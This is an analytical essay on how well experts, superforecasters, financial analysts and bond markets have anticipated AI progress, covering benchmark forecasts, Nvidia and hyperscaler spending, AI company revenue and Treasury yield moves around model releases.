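When the 2024 survey asked when machines could do every occupation, the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than the median answer to the other question. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so the gap suggests that most respondents had no settled view. Where the respondents work may also matter. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample of 1,580 people probably included too few from the leading AI companies, because those companies have been publishing less at academic conferences.

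The researchers surveyed in December 2024 also estimated when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. On 8 September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that estimate, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. The company used as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

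The evidence for that miss goes beyond one spectacular case. Epoch AI keeps a list of 49 unsolved problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn, AI had solved five of them on its own and another five with human help. Those ten included one of the three problems classed as potential breakthroughs. The total is about a fifth of the list, far more than the researchers expected but much less than the roughly 90% that the best models score on FrontierMath's hardest questions with known answers.

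### The LEAP panel and Todd's scorecard

Since summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That averages 4% a year over 15 years, and the event happened in roughly the first year.

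Some public evidence pointed to an early solution. In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Panellists who gave high probabilities often cited this statement, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or distrusted corporate announcements. Such distrust was generally reasonable, since many company forecasts have failed, but this statement was useful evidence even though a rival company announced the solution.

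Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and published a scorecard of the previous 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it by less, and that only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. By his account, a forecaster would have done well by assuming that events these leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

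His own forecasts were higher than most, but he counts two of the five he made for LEAP as misses, both much too slow. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. The table shows his main forecasts of capability and use:

| Question | Most other forecasters | Todd | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Lower than Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
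| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) score, end of 2026 | Lower than Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in spring; 6 looks on course |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% by end of 2025 |

Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, so the actual score was more than three years ahead of his forecast. He thinks only the forecast for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment so far.

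He blames his low forecasts on averaging the old trend with the faster new one and on misreading progress on a logarithmic scale. He also gave too little weight to the chance of further acceleration. He says that he had corrected the first two mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

If Todd gave the faster trend about half the weight and his forecast was still well above most of the panel's, the other forecasters probably gave it much less than half.

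### Forecasts that were close or too high

The 421 people who answered the AI Digest's survey for 2025 did much better. This table compares their median forecasts with the results that Epoch AI reports. The last column divides the gain they predicted by the gain that occurred, starting from the best scores after OpenAI announced o3:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Share of gain predicted |
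|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |

Two forecasts were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. On SWE-bench, some respondents reasoned correctly that companies were training their models specifically for the test and that scores rise fastest in the middle of their range, but their forecasts were still too high.

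The respondents were unusually interested in AI. Those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of when machines will replace workers.

The good FrontierMath forecast also depended on timing. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) explains that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, so some people answered before OpenAI announced o3 and some after. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median forecast from before the announcement had been surpassed by the end of 2024, a year early. People who answered later gave much higher forecasts. They took account of public news promptly, and without it the group's forecast would have been badly wrong.

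Forecasters did less well on questions about AI's effects. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risks from its models to "high", which it did. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. Their largest error was underestimating AI companies' revenue by half.

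The *AI 2027* scenario overestimated AI progress in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. They had also expected one company to lead its rivals by three to nine months, and now put the lead at no more than two months. Their first grading found that progress was 65% as fast as predicted, averaged across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, mostly because nearly half of them were about computing power, which grew roughly as predicted.

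How accurately Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) forecast time horizons depends on which of their forecasts is graded. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of their 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had published, which contained an error. A note they later added to their scenario, *AI 2027*, also says that they considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but that their median dates were somewhat later. Progress at 65% or 75% of the scenario's speed may therefore have been close to what they expected overall.

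Well-known individuals have a worse record. Four of the five settled predictions in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) failed. One was Hinton's. In the other three, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce, all by the end of 2025. The site chooses "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than most. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, so its results are compatible with Todd's view that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

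The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, graded its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Readers can't judge this 48% hit rate without knowing how likely the forecasters thought each event was, because a forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance should be wrong half the time.

Forecasters can also be overconfident in both directions. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked his readers for 90% confidence intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On one question, about programming contests, the intervals were so narrow and so far apart that no result could fall inside more than half of them. If everyone had been well calibrated, about 90% of the intervals would have contained the result. So Carlini could show, before anyone knew the answer, that many readers were overconfident. He found overconfidence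 both among people expecting rapid transformation and among people expecting AI to prove useless.

### Underreaction, bad luck or selective scoring?

Correlated errors explain part of forecasters' record. Forecasts for MATH, MMLU and the Mathematical Olympiad were likely to be wrong together because they all depended on how quickly language models learned to reason.

Counting forecasting exercises instead of benchmarks avoids including the same surprise several times. Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament and LEAP mostly produced forecasts that were too low, while the AI Digest's survey had mixed results. If each exercise were equally likely to err in either direction, at least three out of four would be too low about 31% of the time. The count is therefore weak evidence of a systematic error, and the case for one depends more on the size of the misses.

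Selective scoring makes the misses look larger. Graders can score a forecast of when AI will do something early only if AI does it early. The gold medal in 2025 showed at once that anyone who had expected it in 2035 was too pessimistic, but nobody can show that a forecast is too optimistic until its date has passed. The same applies to the Navier–Stokes problem and the unit distance conjecture. Questions about a score on a fixed date, such as those in Steinhardt's contest and the AI Digest's survey, avoid this problem, so they are the fairest tests. Their results range from a huge miss on MATH to near-perfect forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench.

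Graders also choose which claims to score. Witt picked four predictions from Aschenbrenner's essay and found that all had come true. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight predictions from the same essay and found three on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), and four open or too early to judge.

Questions about AI may also be harder than others. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site. Metaculus forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points on all questions, but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. He adds that Metaculus may have picked difficult AI questions.

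The best evidence of underreaction comes from forecasts that people revised in the right direction, but by too little. The researchers' median date for proving publishable theorems moved from 2066 in the first survey to 2037 in the second, which was still 11 years too late if the unit distance result counts. Their dates for machines that can do every task also moved earlier in every survey. Different people answered each time, though, so part of the change could reflect who replied. The tournament gives a clearer example because its participants could see that Minerva had proved the previous forecasts for MATH wrong. Superforecasters still gave less than a 10% chance to the score that models later reached.

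Forecasters had reasons for caution. Hadshar reports that when some teams pointed to impressive recent progress, others replied that this gave too much weight to the recent past and too little to the longer view. They also doubted that scaling laws would hold. This kind of caution works well in most subjects, where unusual bursts of progress tend to fade, and more of it would have improved the green-technology forecasts. It made the AI forecasts less accurate because recent progress was a better guide than the longer view.

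### Revised timelines in 2026

Forecasters have revised their views since then, but mostly in small steps. In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question about how AI in 2040 will compare with earlier technologies, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are better evidence that forecasters updated their views than the changes between researcher surveys, because the same people answered both times.

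The panel also forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Their longer forecasts implied a sharp slowdown. Reaching 3.4 hours in December means doubling about every seven months. Reaching 8 hours takes only 1.2 more doublings, but the median expert expected that in 2030, which implies more than two years per doubling. The two medians may come from different people, and anyone who thinks progress might stop will give late dates. Even so, this looks like the expectation of a break in the trend that Aschenbrenner complained about. The median superforecaster said 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown.

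LEAP's panellists also predicted when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The definition requires AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs at most five times as much as human labour. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

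Those dates make AGI seem closer than the experts' forecasts imply, because they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. An 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with half of that falling by 2050, gives a 40% chance by 2050. If we interpolate between the experts' dates, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. Questions about what other panellists will believe are also easy to misreport. The institute corrected its report and its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out an error of this kind.

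Superforecasters have probably changed their forecasts a lot since 2022. After the tournament, they gave a median 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply or transform the economy to a similar degree. In 2022, they gave a 3.8% chance of 15% annual world growth by 2070. The definitions differ, and the 2022 answers were not fully consistent. Superforecasters gave only a 3% chance of the same growth by 2100, which can't be lower than the chance by 2070. Participants' accuracy on the scored short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it doesn't help us decide whose long-term forecasts to trust.

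The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that an AI company would value more than all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than the forecasters had thought. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier.

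METR's report on Anthropic produced a much larger change in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was already speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening so soon had been less than 4%. All of them now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

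Three revisions toward earlier dates in one year do not prove that these forecasters underreacted, since three revisions that were each equally likely to go either way would all go the same way a quarter of the time. But in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that many people who changed their minds in November were correcting an earlier failure. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how quickly they were progressing, and he asked what people had expected METR to find. If they expected a report of rapid acceleration, they should have moved their forecasts before it came out.

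Others had good reason to wait for METR, an outside evaluator, because companies benefit from exaggerating their progress. But they still cannot check most of what METR saw. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and whose earlier estimates Chow and colleagues used, also called for far more concrete evidence.

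## Have financial analysts and suppliers underestimated demand for AI?

Companies publish accounts, so forecasts of AI sales and spending are easier to check than METR's findings at Anthropic. Since 2023, financial analysts' forecasts have usually been close for the next quarter but much too low for the next year or two. Analysts could probably have avoided some of these errors, because they repeated the same one for several years. But AI companies, which had better information, have also underestimated their own sales.

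### Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. In May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, analysts expected Nvidia to take in $7.2 billion in the following quarter. Nvidia then forecast $11 billion, according to an article on TradingView.

Later forecasts of Nvidia's quarterly revenue were much closer. ChartMill's *NVIDIA CORP (1NVDA.MI) Earnings History & Surprises* (2026) shows that revenue was within 2% of the consensus estimate in all four quarters of the year to January 2026, and slightly below it in two. Kyal's *Nvidia postQ* (2026) puts revenue for the quarter reported in August 2026 at $96.2 billion, 4.2% above the consensus.

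These small errors are weak evidence of what analysts believe about AI, because Nvidia tells them roughly what to expect. Before the August results, analysts forecast $105.4 billion for the next quarter. Nvidia then forecast $108 billion, and by November the analysts' consensus was $108.7 billion, according to REX Shares' *Earnings Watch* (2026).

Forecasts made a year ahead are more informative, because Nvidia had never issued guidance that far out before August 2026. Visible Alpha's *Nvidia (NVDA) Earnings Preview* (2024) compares the consensus on the eve of a set of results with the consensus a year earlier. Later previews by Visible Alpha, its owner S&P Global (2025) and Otto (2026) do the same for other quarters. All the figures are for Nvidia's data-centre business, which sells the AI chips:

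| Quarter ending | Early forecast | Forecast just before results | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $4.9 billion (January 2023) | $16.9 billion | 245% |
| April 2024 | $5.1 billion (January 2023) | $21.2 billion | 316% |
| January 2025 | $22.2 billion (January 2024) | $34.0 billion | 53% |
| April 2025 | $21.6 billion (January 2024) | $39.1 billion | 81% |
| April 2026 | $53.8 billion (June 2025) | $72.8 billion | 35% |

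The percentage errors shrank, but every early forecast was too low, by between $12 billion and $19 billion.

Multi-year forecasts did worse. In *Nvidia*, published the day after the company's surprise in May 2023, Morningstar analyst Davuluri (2023) raised the expected growth of data-centre revenue over five years from 19% to 30% a year. Starting from $15 billion, that gives about $56 billion in the year to January 2028. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Finance professor Damodaran (2023) cited estimates that the whole AI chip market would be worth $200 billion to $300 billion in 2030. By May 2026, analysts expected Nvidia alone to take in $343 billion from data centres in the year to January 2027.

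The January 2024 forecasts give some support to Aschenbrenner's remark that Nvidia analysts thought 2024 might be close to the peak. They had data-centre revenue slipping from $22.2 billion in one quarter to $21.6 billion in the next. (The second figure may be a misprint, because S&P Global's *Nvidia Earnings Preview* (2025) describes the later rise to $39.1 billion as "almost 50%", which would need a starting point of about $26 billion.)

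But the remark was out of date by the time he published in June. At the end of May, analysts expected data-centre revenue to grow by 38%, to $144 billion, in the year to January 2026, according to S&P Global (2024). Actual revenue was roughly $190 billion, assuming data centres kept the 88% share of Nvidia's revenue that they had in the first half of that year. This matched the highest estimate any analyst had published.

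Small quarterly surprises could also mislead people about growth. In November 2024, Nvidia's guidance for the next quarter beat the consensus by only $400 million. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's forecast magic fades as analysts catch up to reality* (2024) presented this as a sign that very rapid growth was fading. Annual growth slowed to 56% by mid-2025 but was 106% a year later.

In August 2026 Nvidia gave its first forecast for a whole year ahead. It expected revenue to grow by about 70% in the year to January 2028, to $690 billion or more (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). Analysts had expected 44% growth, to $570 billion. Nvidia may not reach its target. Its shares rose only about 4% in after-hours trading, perhaps because investors had already expected more than analysts' published figures, or because they doubted that the growth would last. Gil Luria, an analyst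 who spoke to Roytburg, favoured the second explanation: "They're so good that nobody believes it can continue."

Analysts have also overestimated Nvidia's revenue. According to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 2023 Earnings Hit $8.29B Quarterly Revenue Record*, they expected $8.44 billion for the quarter after May 2022. Actual revenue was about $6.7 billion, and a surplus of unsold chips was still hurting Nvidia's gaming sales a year later. The shortfall gave analysts some reason to be cautious in early 2023.

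### Spending by the cloud companies

Nvidia's largest customers are the hyperscalers, a handful of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet that run enormous data centres. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) compares analysts' forecasts of their capital spending (what they spend on buildings and equipment) with the results. This table adds 2026 and uses the totals in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* to calculate growth:

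| Year | Growth expected around the start of the year | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 20% | 56% |
| 2025 | About 20% | 73% |
| 2026 | 27% | 87% (estimate) |

By the end of 2025, anyone could see that the forecasts had been far too low two years running, yet analysts raised their growth forecast only slightly. This is better evidence of avoidable error than one large miss would be. Goldman Sachs pointed out the pattern in December 2025. It also noted that earlier investment booms had been larger relative to the economy, and suggested that spending in 2026 could exceed the consensus of $527 billion by as much as $200 billion. In August 2026, Barron's' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026) put the year's total at about $799 billion, more than even Goldman's high-end figure.

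Forecasts for 2026 spending have risen repeatedly. Barton, in *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, wrote that the consensus had reached $518 billion, 65% above its level at the beginning of 2025, which must have been about $314 billion. The latest estimate is two and a half times that early-2025 level. A long series of revisions in the same direction suggests underreaction, but the companies were also changing their plans, and analysts could hardly have known about spending that the companies had not yet decided on. In July, for example, Alphabet raised the top of its planned range for the year from $190 billion to $205 billion.

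Analysts also underestimated this spending before the AI boom. Barron's found that over the past decade, they had raised their initial forecast for a given year by an average of 33%. They have already raised their forecast for 2027 by 183%.

The longest forecasts come closest to showing that analysts expect a break in the trend. Vanguard's consensus forecast puts spending at about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion every year after that until 2030, so growth would almost stop after 2027. Growth has to slow eventually, because at 80% a year spending would reach about $8 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of the current US economy. But nobody knows whether analysts have the date right.

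The underestimates of Nvidia's sales and of hyperscalers' spending are largely the same error. Hyperscalers accounted for $48.7 billion of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter reported in August, so anyone who underestimated their spending would have underestimated Nvidia's sales too.

### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

Spending on data centres shows what companies expect customers to want. The revenue of AI developers shows what customers pay for, and forecasters have underestimated that as well:

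- **Metaculus, early 2025.** Seven forecasters answered Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) annualised revenues at the end of 2025. Their median was $15.7 billion, and the total was about $30 billion.
- **Founders and investors, late 2025.** At an AI conference, the median answer to a survey reported by The Verge was that OpenAI's annualised revenue would be $30 billion at the end of 2026. It had passed $40 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026).
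- **Superforecasters.** They expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July.
- ***AI 2027*.** The scenario had the leading AI company at $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may be too high. Anthropic's $80 billion in October and OpenAI's $40 billion in August add up to $120 billion, so the total would have to grow very fast in the last weeks of the year.

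The companies also underestimated their own growth. All-In Predictions (2025), a site that tracks claims made on a business podcast, records a host citing leaked forecasts that put Anthropic's 2027 revenue at about $35 billion. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone, according to Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026). If insiders who could see unreleased models and customers' orders forecast far too low, an outsider's low forecast is poor evidence that the outsider neglected public information.

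Most of these figures are run rates, which project a short period of sales over a whole year. Evans (2026) explains that Anthropic multiplies its revenue from the previous 28 days by 13. Evans adds that Anthropic counts revenue before it pays the cloud companies that resell its models, while OpenAI counts what is left afterwards. Adding the two run rates therefore mixes revenue before and after those payments.

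A run rate is not directly comparable with annual revenue, which includes the early months when sales are lower. Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness, projects that Anthropic's run rate will be $420 billion to $1.2 trillion at the end of 2027. That corresponds to revenue for the year of only about 1.6 to 3 times the $130 billion that analysts expect.

Analysts expect Anthropic to take in $54.7 billion in 2026, which leaves about $21.5 billion for the last quarter, an annual rate of $86 billion. If the run rate is $90 billion when 2027 begins, it has to double during the year to produce the revenue they forecast. That is much slower than in 2026, when it rose from $9 billion to $80 billion in ten months, but growth had already slowed by autumn. The run rate rose from $65 billion to $80 billion between July and October, a pace that would multiply it by 2.3 in a year, so analysts are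 roughly extending the latest trend. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) show that the forecast depends heavily on which trend one extends. Carrying the third quarter's slowdown forward gives revenue of $82 billion next year, while the slowest of the eight past growth rates they measured gives $193 billion.

Analysts can also be more optimistic than the company. Anthropic projected 2028 revenue of $190-200 billion, according to CNA's August article *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (2026). By late November, the analyst consensus for that year was about $248 billion, according to *Mega-bulish für die Anthropic-Aktie* (2026).

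### Did suppliers build too little?

Suppliers show what they expect by how much capacity they build, and for years they have built less than customers wanted. Nvidia said in May 2024 that it was short of supply and would remain so into the next year. Fierce Network's *Alphabet, Microsoft can't keep up with cloud demand* described the same problem at cloud companies in early 2025. In August 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that demand was growing by much more than 70%, but that the company had only enough supply to grow by 70%.

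It is tempting to conclude that suppliers didn't believe in AI. But a supplier with perfectly accurate beliefs may still choose to run short. Suppose a factory, whether it makes chips, memory or gas turbines, costs *k* a year for each unit of capacity and earns *m* from each unit that customers use. Another unit is worth building only if

P × m > k

where P is the probability that customers will need it. If *k* is 60 and *m* is 100, the supplier should stop building once that probability falls to 60%. It will then expect a shortage more often than not. Higher prices during a shortage give suppliers with few competitors even less reason to hurry.

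They also had good reasons to fear overbuilding. Damodaran pointed out that chipmaking is cyclical and that the industry's revenue grew by only single-digit percentages a year between 2001 and 2020. Goldman Sachs calculated that hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the peak of the late-1990s telecoms boom, relative to the size of the economy, and they are now on course to spend more than that. In Barron's, the financial historian John Turner describes the dot-com and railway booms as "useful" bubbles, which left valuable infrastructure even though many investors lost money.

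If caution explains the shortages, suppliers should expand faster when customers take on more of the risk. There are signs of this in Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity, which have risen from $119 billion to $279 billion, although the company attributes the increase to higher memory prices, so the quantity may have grown much less. Suppliers sometimes expanded quickly even before this. In spring 2024, the research firm I/O Fund cited an estimate that the chipmaker TSMC would raise its monthly capacity for advanced packaging, a late step in making AI chips, from 15,000 to 40,000 units within the year. I/O Fund used this public figure to argue, correctly, that Nvidia's revenue would be much higher than the consensus forecast.

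Suppliers may now be overestimating demand instead. Nvidia has announced nearly $50 billion of investments in leading AI developers, and has guaranteed up to $108.5 billion of other companies' obligations, mostly for a site that will supply computing to OpenAI. Some of its sales therefore depend on its own money and credit, which makes them weaker evidence of independent demand. Anthropic has signed contracts for about $895 billion of computing, more than 16 times its expected revenue for 2026, and will owe the money even if its sales fall short.

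Even so, Anthropic recently had too little computing power. It attributed a fall in its third-quarter profit margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, which it presumably needed because it had not reserved enough in advance. Few companies have been more confident about AI progress, so a shortage of computing power is weak evidence that the people who planned capacity doubted that progress.

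## How do bond yields move when new AI models are released?

Share prices and sales forecasts mostly reflect what people expect from AI companies. Nvidia's shares could rise because investors expect it to sell more chips, even if they think AI won't change most people's lives. A US government bond pays a fixed amount on a fixed date, regardless of how AI companies perform. AI can still affect the bond's price by changing how much people value having money on that date, which depends on how rich they expect to be and whether they expect to be alive. If bond prices move when AI companies release new models, some investors probably expect AI to affect the whole economy.

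The level of interest rates is hard to interpret because many things besides AI influence it, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how rates changed around model releases. Slow influences, such as an ageing population, barely change in a few weeks, and unrelated news should be about as common around release dates as at other times.

### Thirty releases and two tests

A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it today and holds it until it matures, so the yield falls when the price rises. The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies whose models most consistently ranked near the top of a public leaderboard. The releases fall on 30 dates, from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to that of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi measured how yields changed from 30 trading days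 (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it, and also used a shorter window of 15 trading days on each side.

Sixteen of the releases were in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. For example, 24 November 2025 was eight trading days after the release of GPT-5.1, four after Gemini 3 Pro and 12 before GPT-5.2. Andrews and Farboodi dealt with this by fitting the equation

change in yield on day t = sum of α(j) over all nearby releases + noise

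Here j is the number of trading days between a release and day t, and α(j) is the average change associated with that distance. Adding up all the α's gives the total change over a window. The method assumes that the effects of overlapping releases add together.

Yields move a lot for other reasons. On 22 October 2026, some fell by as much as 20 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in a day, when AI shares were slumping, France's finances were worrying investors and tensions were rising in the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Treasuries surge as worldwide worries spark rush to safety*. Andrews and Farboodi used two main tests to check whether the changes around releases could be chance:

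- **Permutation test.** They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with as many dates in each calendar year as there were real releases, and repeated the calculation for each set. This test assumes that release dates are as good as random within a year, which would be wrong if companies rushed out models in response to their rivals.
- **Time-shift test.** They kept the release calendar intact and slid the record of yields against it by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This test allows for clusters of releases, but it assumes that daily changes in yields follow the same statistical pattern throughout. It also needs 199 trading days of later data, so it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025.

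They then divided the releases using a Metaculus question about when someone will announce the first general AI system. The system has to pass a demanding conversation test, have general robotic abilities and do well on knowledge tests. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, which suggests good news about the pace of AI progress, and later around the time of the other 13.

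### Yields fell, mostly around good news

On average, yields on US government bonds fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after a new AI model's release. The table gives p-values, which are the probabilities of a change at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect and the test's assumptions were correct. Andrews and Farboodi corrected the p-values for testing many maturities at once.

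| Releases | Test | 15-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later forecasts | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with later forecasts | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The longer window gives weaker results because it includes more unrelated news. Anyone who picks the better of the two windows after seeing both should double its p-value. For all 30 releases, the doubled p-values are 0.078 on the permutation test and 0.16 on the time-shift test, which is fairly weak evidence. For the good-news releases, they are 0.014 and 0.06, which is stronger evidence.

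A clear result for one group and an unclear one for the other does not prove that the groups differ. For a more direct comparison, Andrews and Farboodi ranked all the releases twice, by the change in yields and by the change in the Metaculus forecast. In the shorter window, the correlation between the rankings was 0.61 for ten-year inflation-linked bonds and 0.59 for ordinary 20-year bonds, with a corrected p-value of 0.003. The more forecasters brought forward the date of general AI, the more yields tended to fall. In the longer window, the relationship was weak, with a p-value of 0.441.

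Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the pattern depended on one or two unusual events, such as the release of GPT-4 four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, when anxious investors were buying government bonds. When they removed any one, two or three releases, yields still fell around the remaining good-news releases, though some removals made the falls statistically insignificant. The falls in long-term yields also stood out when they drew the random dates only from days with other scheduled news, such as Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and government bond auctions.

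MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* describes an earlier version of the study, whose main sample was 15 releases in 2023 and 2024. The 2025 releases are a useful check because patterns found in old data often disappear in new data. Yields also fell around the nine good-news releases of 2025, although nine are too few for a precise estimate.

### The fall began before the release

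Yields behaved normally until 10 to 15 trading days before a release and then started to fall. Some information gets out early because companies let outside testers use certain models before release. Traders may also have noticed rumours, hints from staff or other signs of progress. This doesn't show which information traders used, or whether they were thinking about the coming model at all.

Researchers disagree about exactly when yields move. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung and Paron with the economist Hanno Lustig, reports that the ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points in a three-day window around 17 releases and by 9.0 over fifteen days. Most of the movement in that smaller sample came close to the release. PIMCO looked only at release days, counting 43 since January 2023. On those days, the real interest rate that bond prices imply for five to ten years ahead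 fell by a total of about one percentage point, even though it rose by about one point over the whole period. PIMCO manages bonds and calls AI potentially good for their prices, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

Andrews and Farboodi found little systematic response in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500 index of large American companies. This is only weak evidence against the bond result. Traders who expected good AI news should have wanted Nvidia's shares too, but shares are so volatile that the test could easily miss a response. Suppose Nvidia's share price typically moves by 3% a day. Over a 61-day window, chance movements would typically add up to about 23%, and averaging over 17 releases would reduce this only to about 6%, so a rise of 5% or even 10% might not stand out.

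### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in the main sample are closed, meaning that customers can use them only through the developer or its partners. Developers of open-weight models publish the numerical values that make up the trained model, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the analysis with 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases:

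| Change in yields on 30-year US government bonds | Basis points |
|---|---|
| Around closed releases | −13 to −18 |
| Around open-weight releases | +11 to +15 |

Bond yields rose around open-weight releases and fell around closed ones, a gap of 27 to 30 basis points (p < 0.01). When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the average change was close to zero. The rise around open-weight releases was less certain than the fall around closed ones, and in some of his checks it was hard to distinguish from the general trend.

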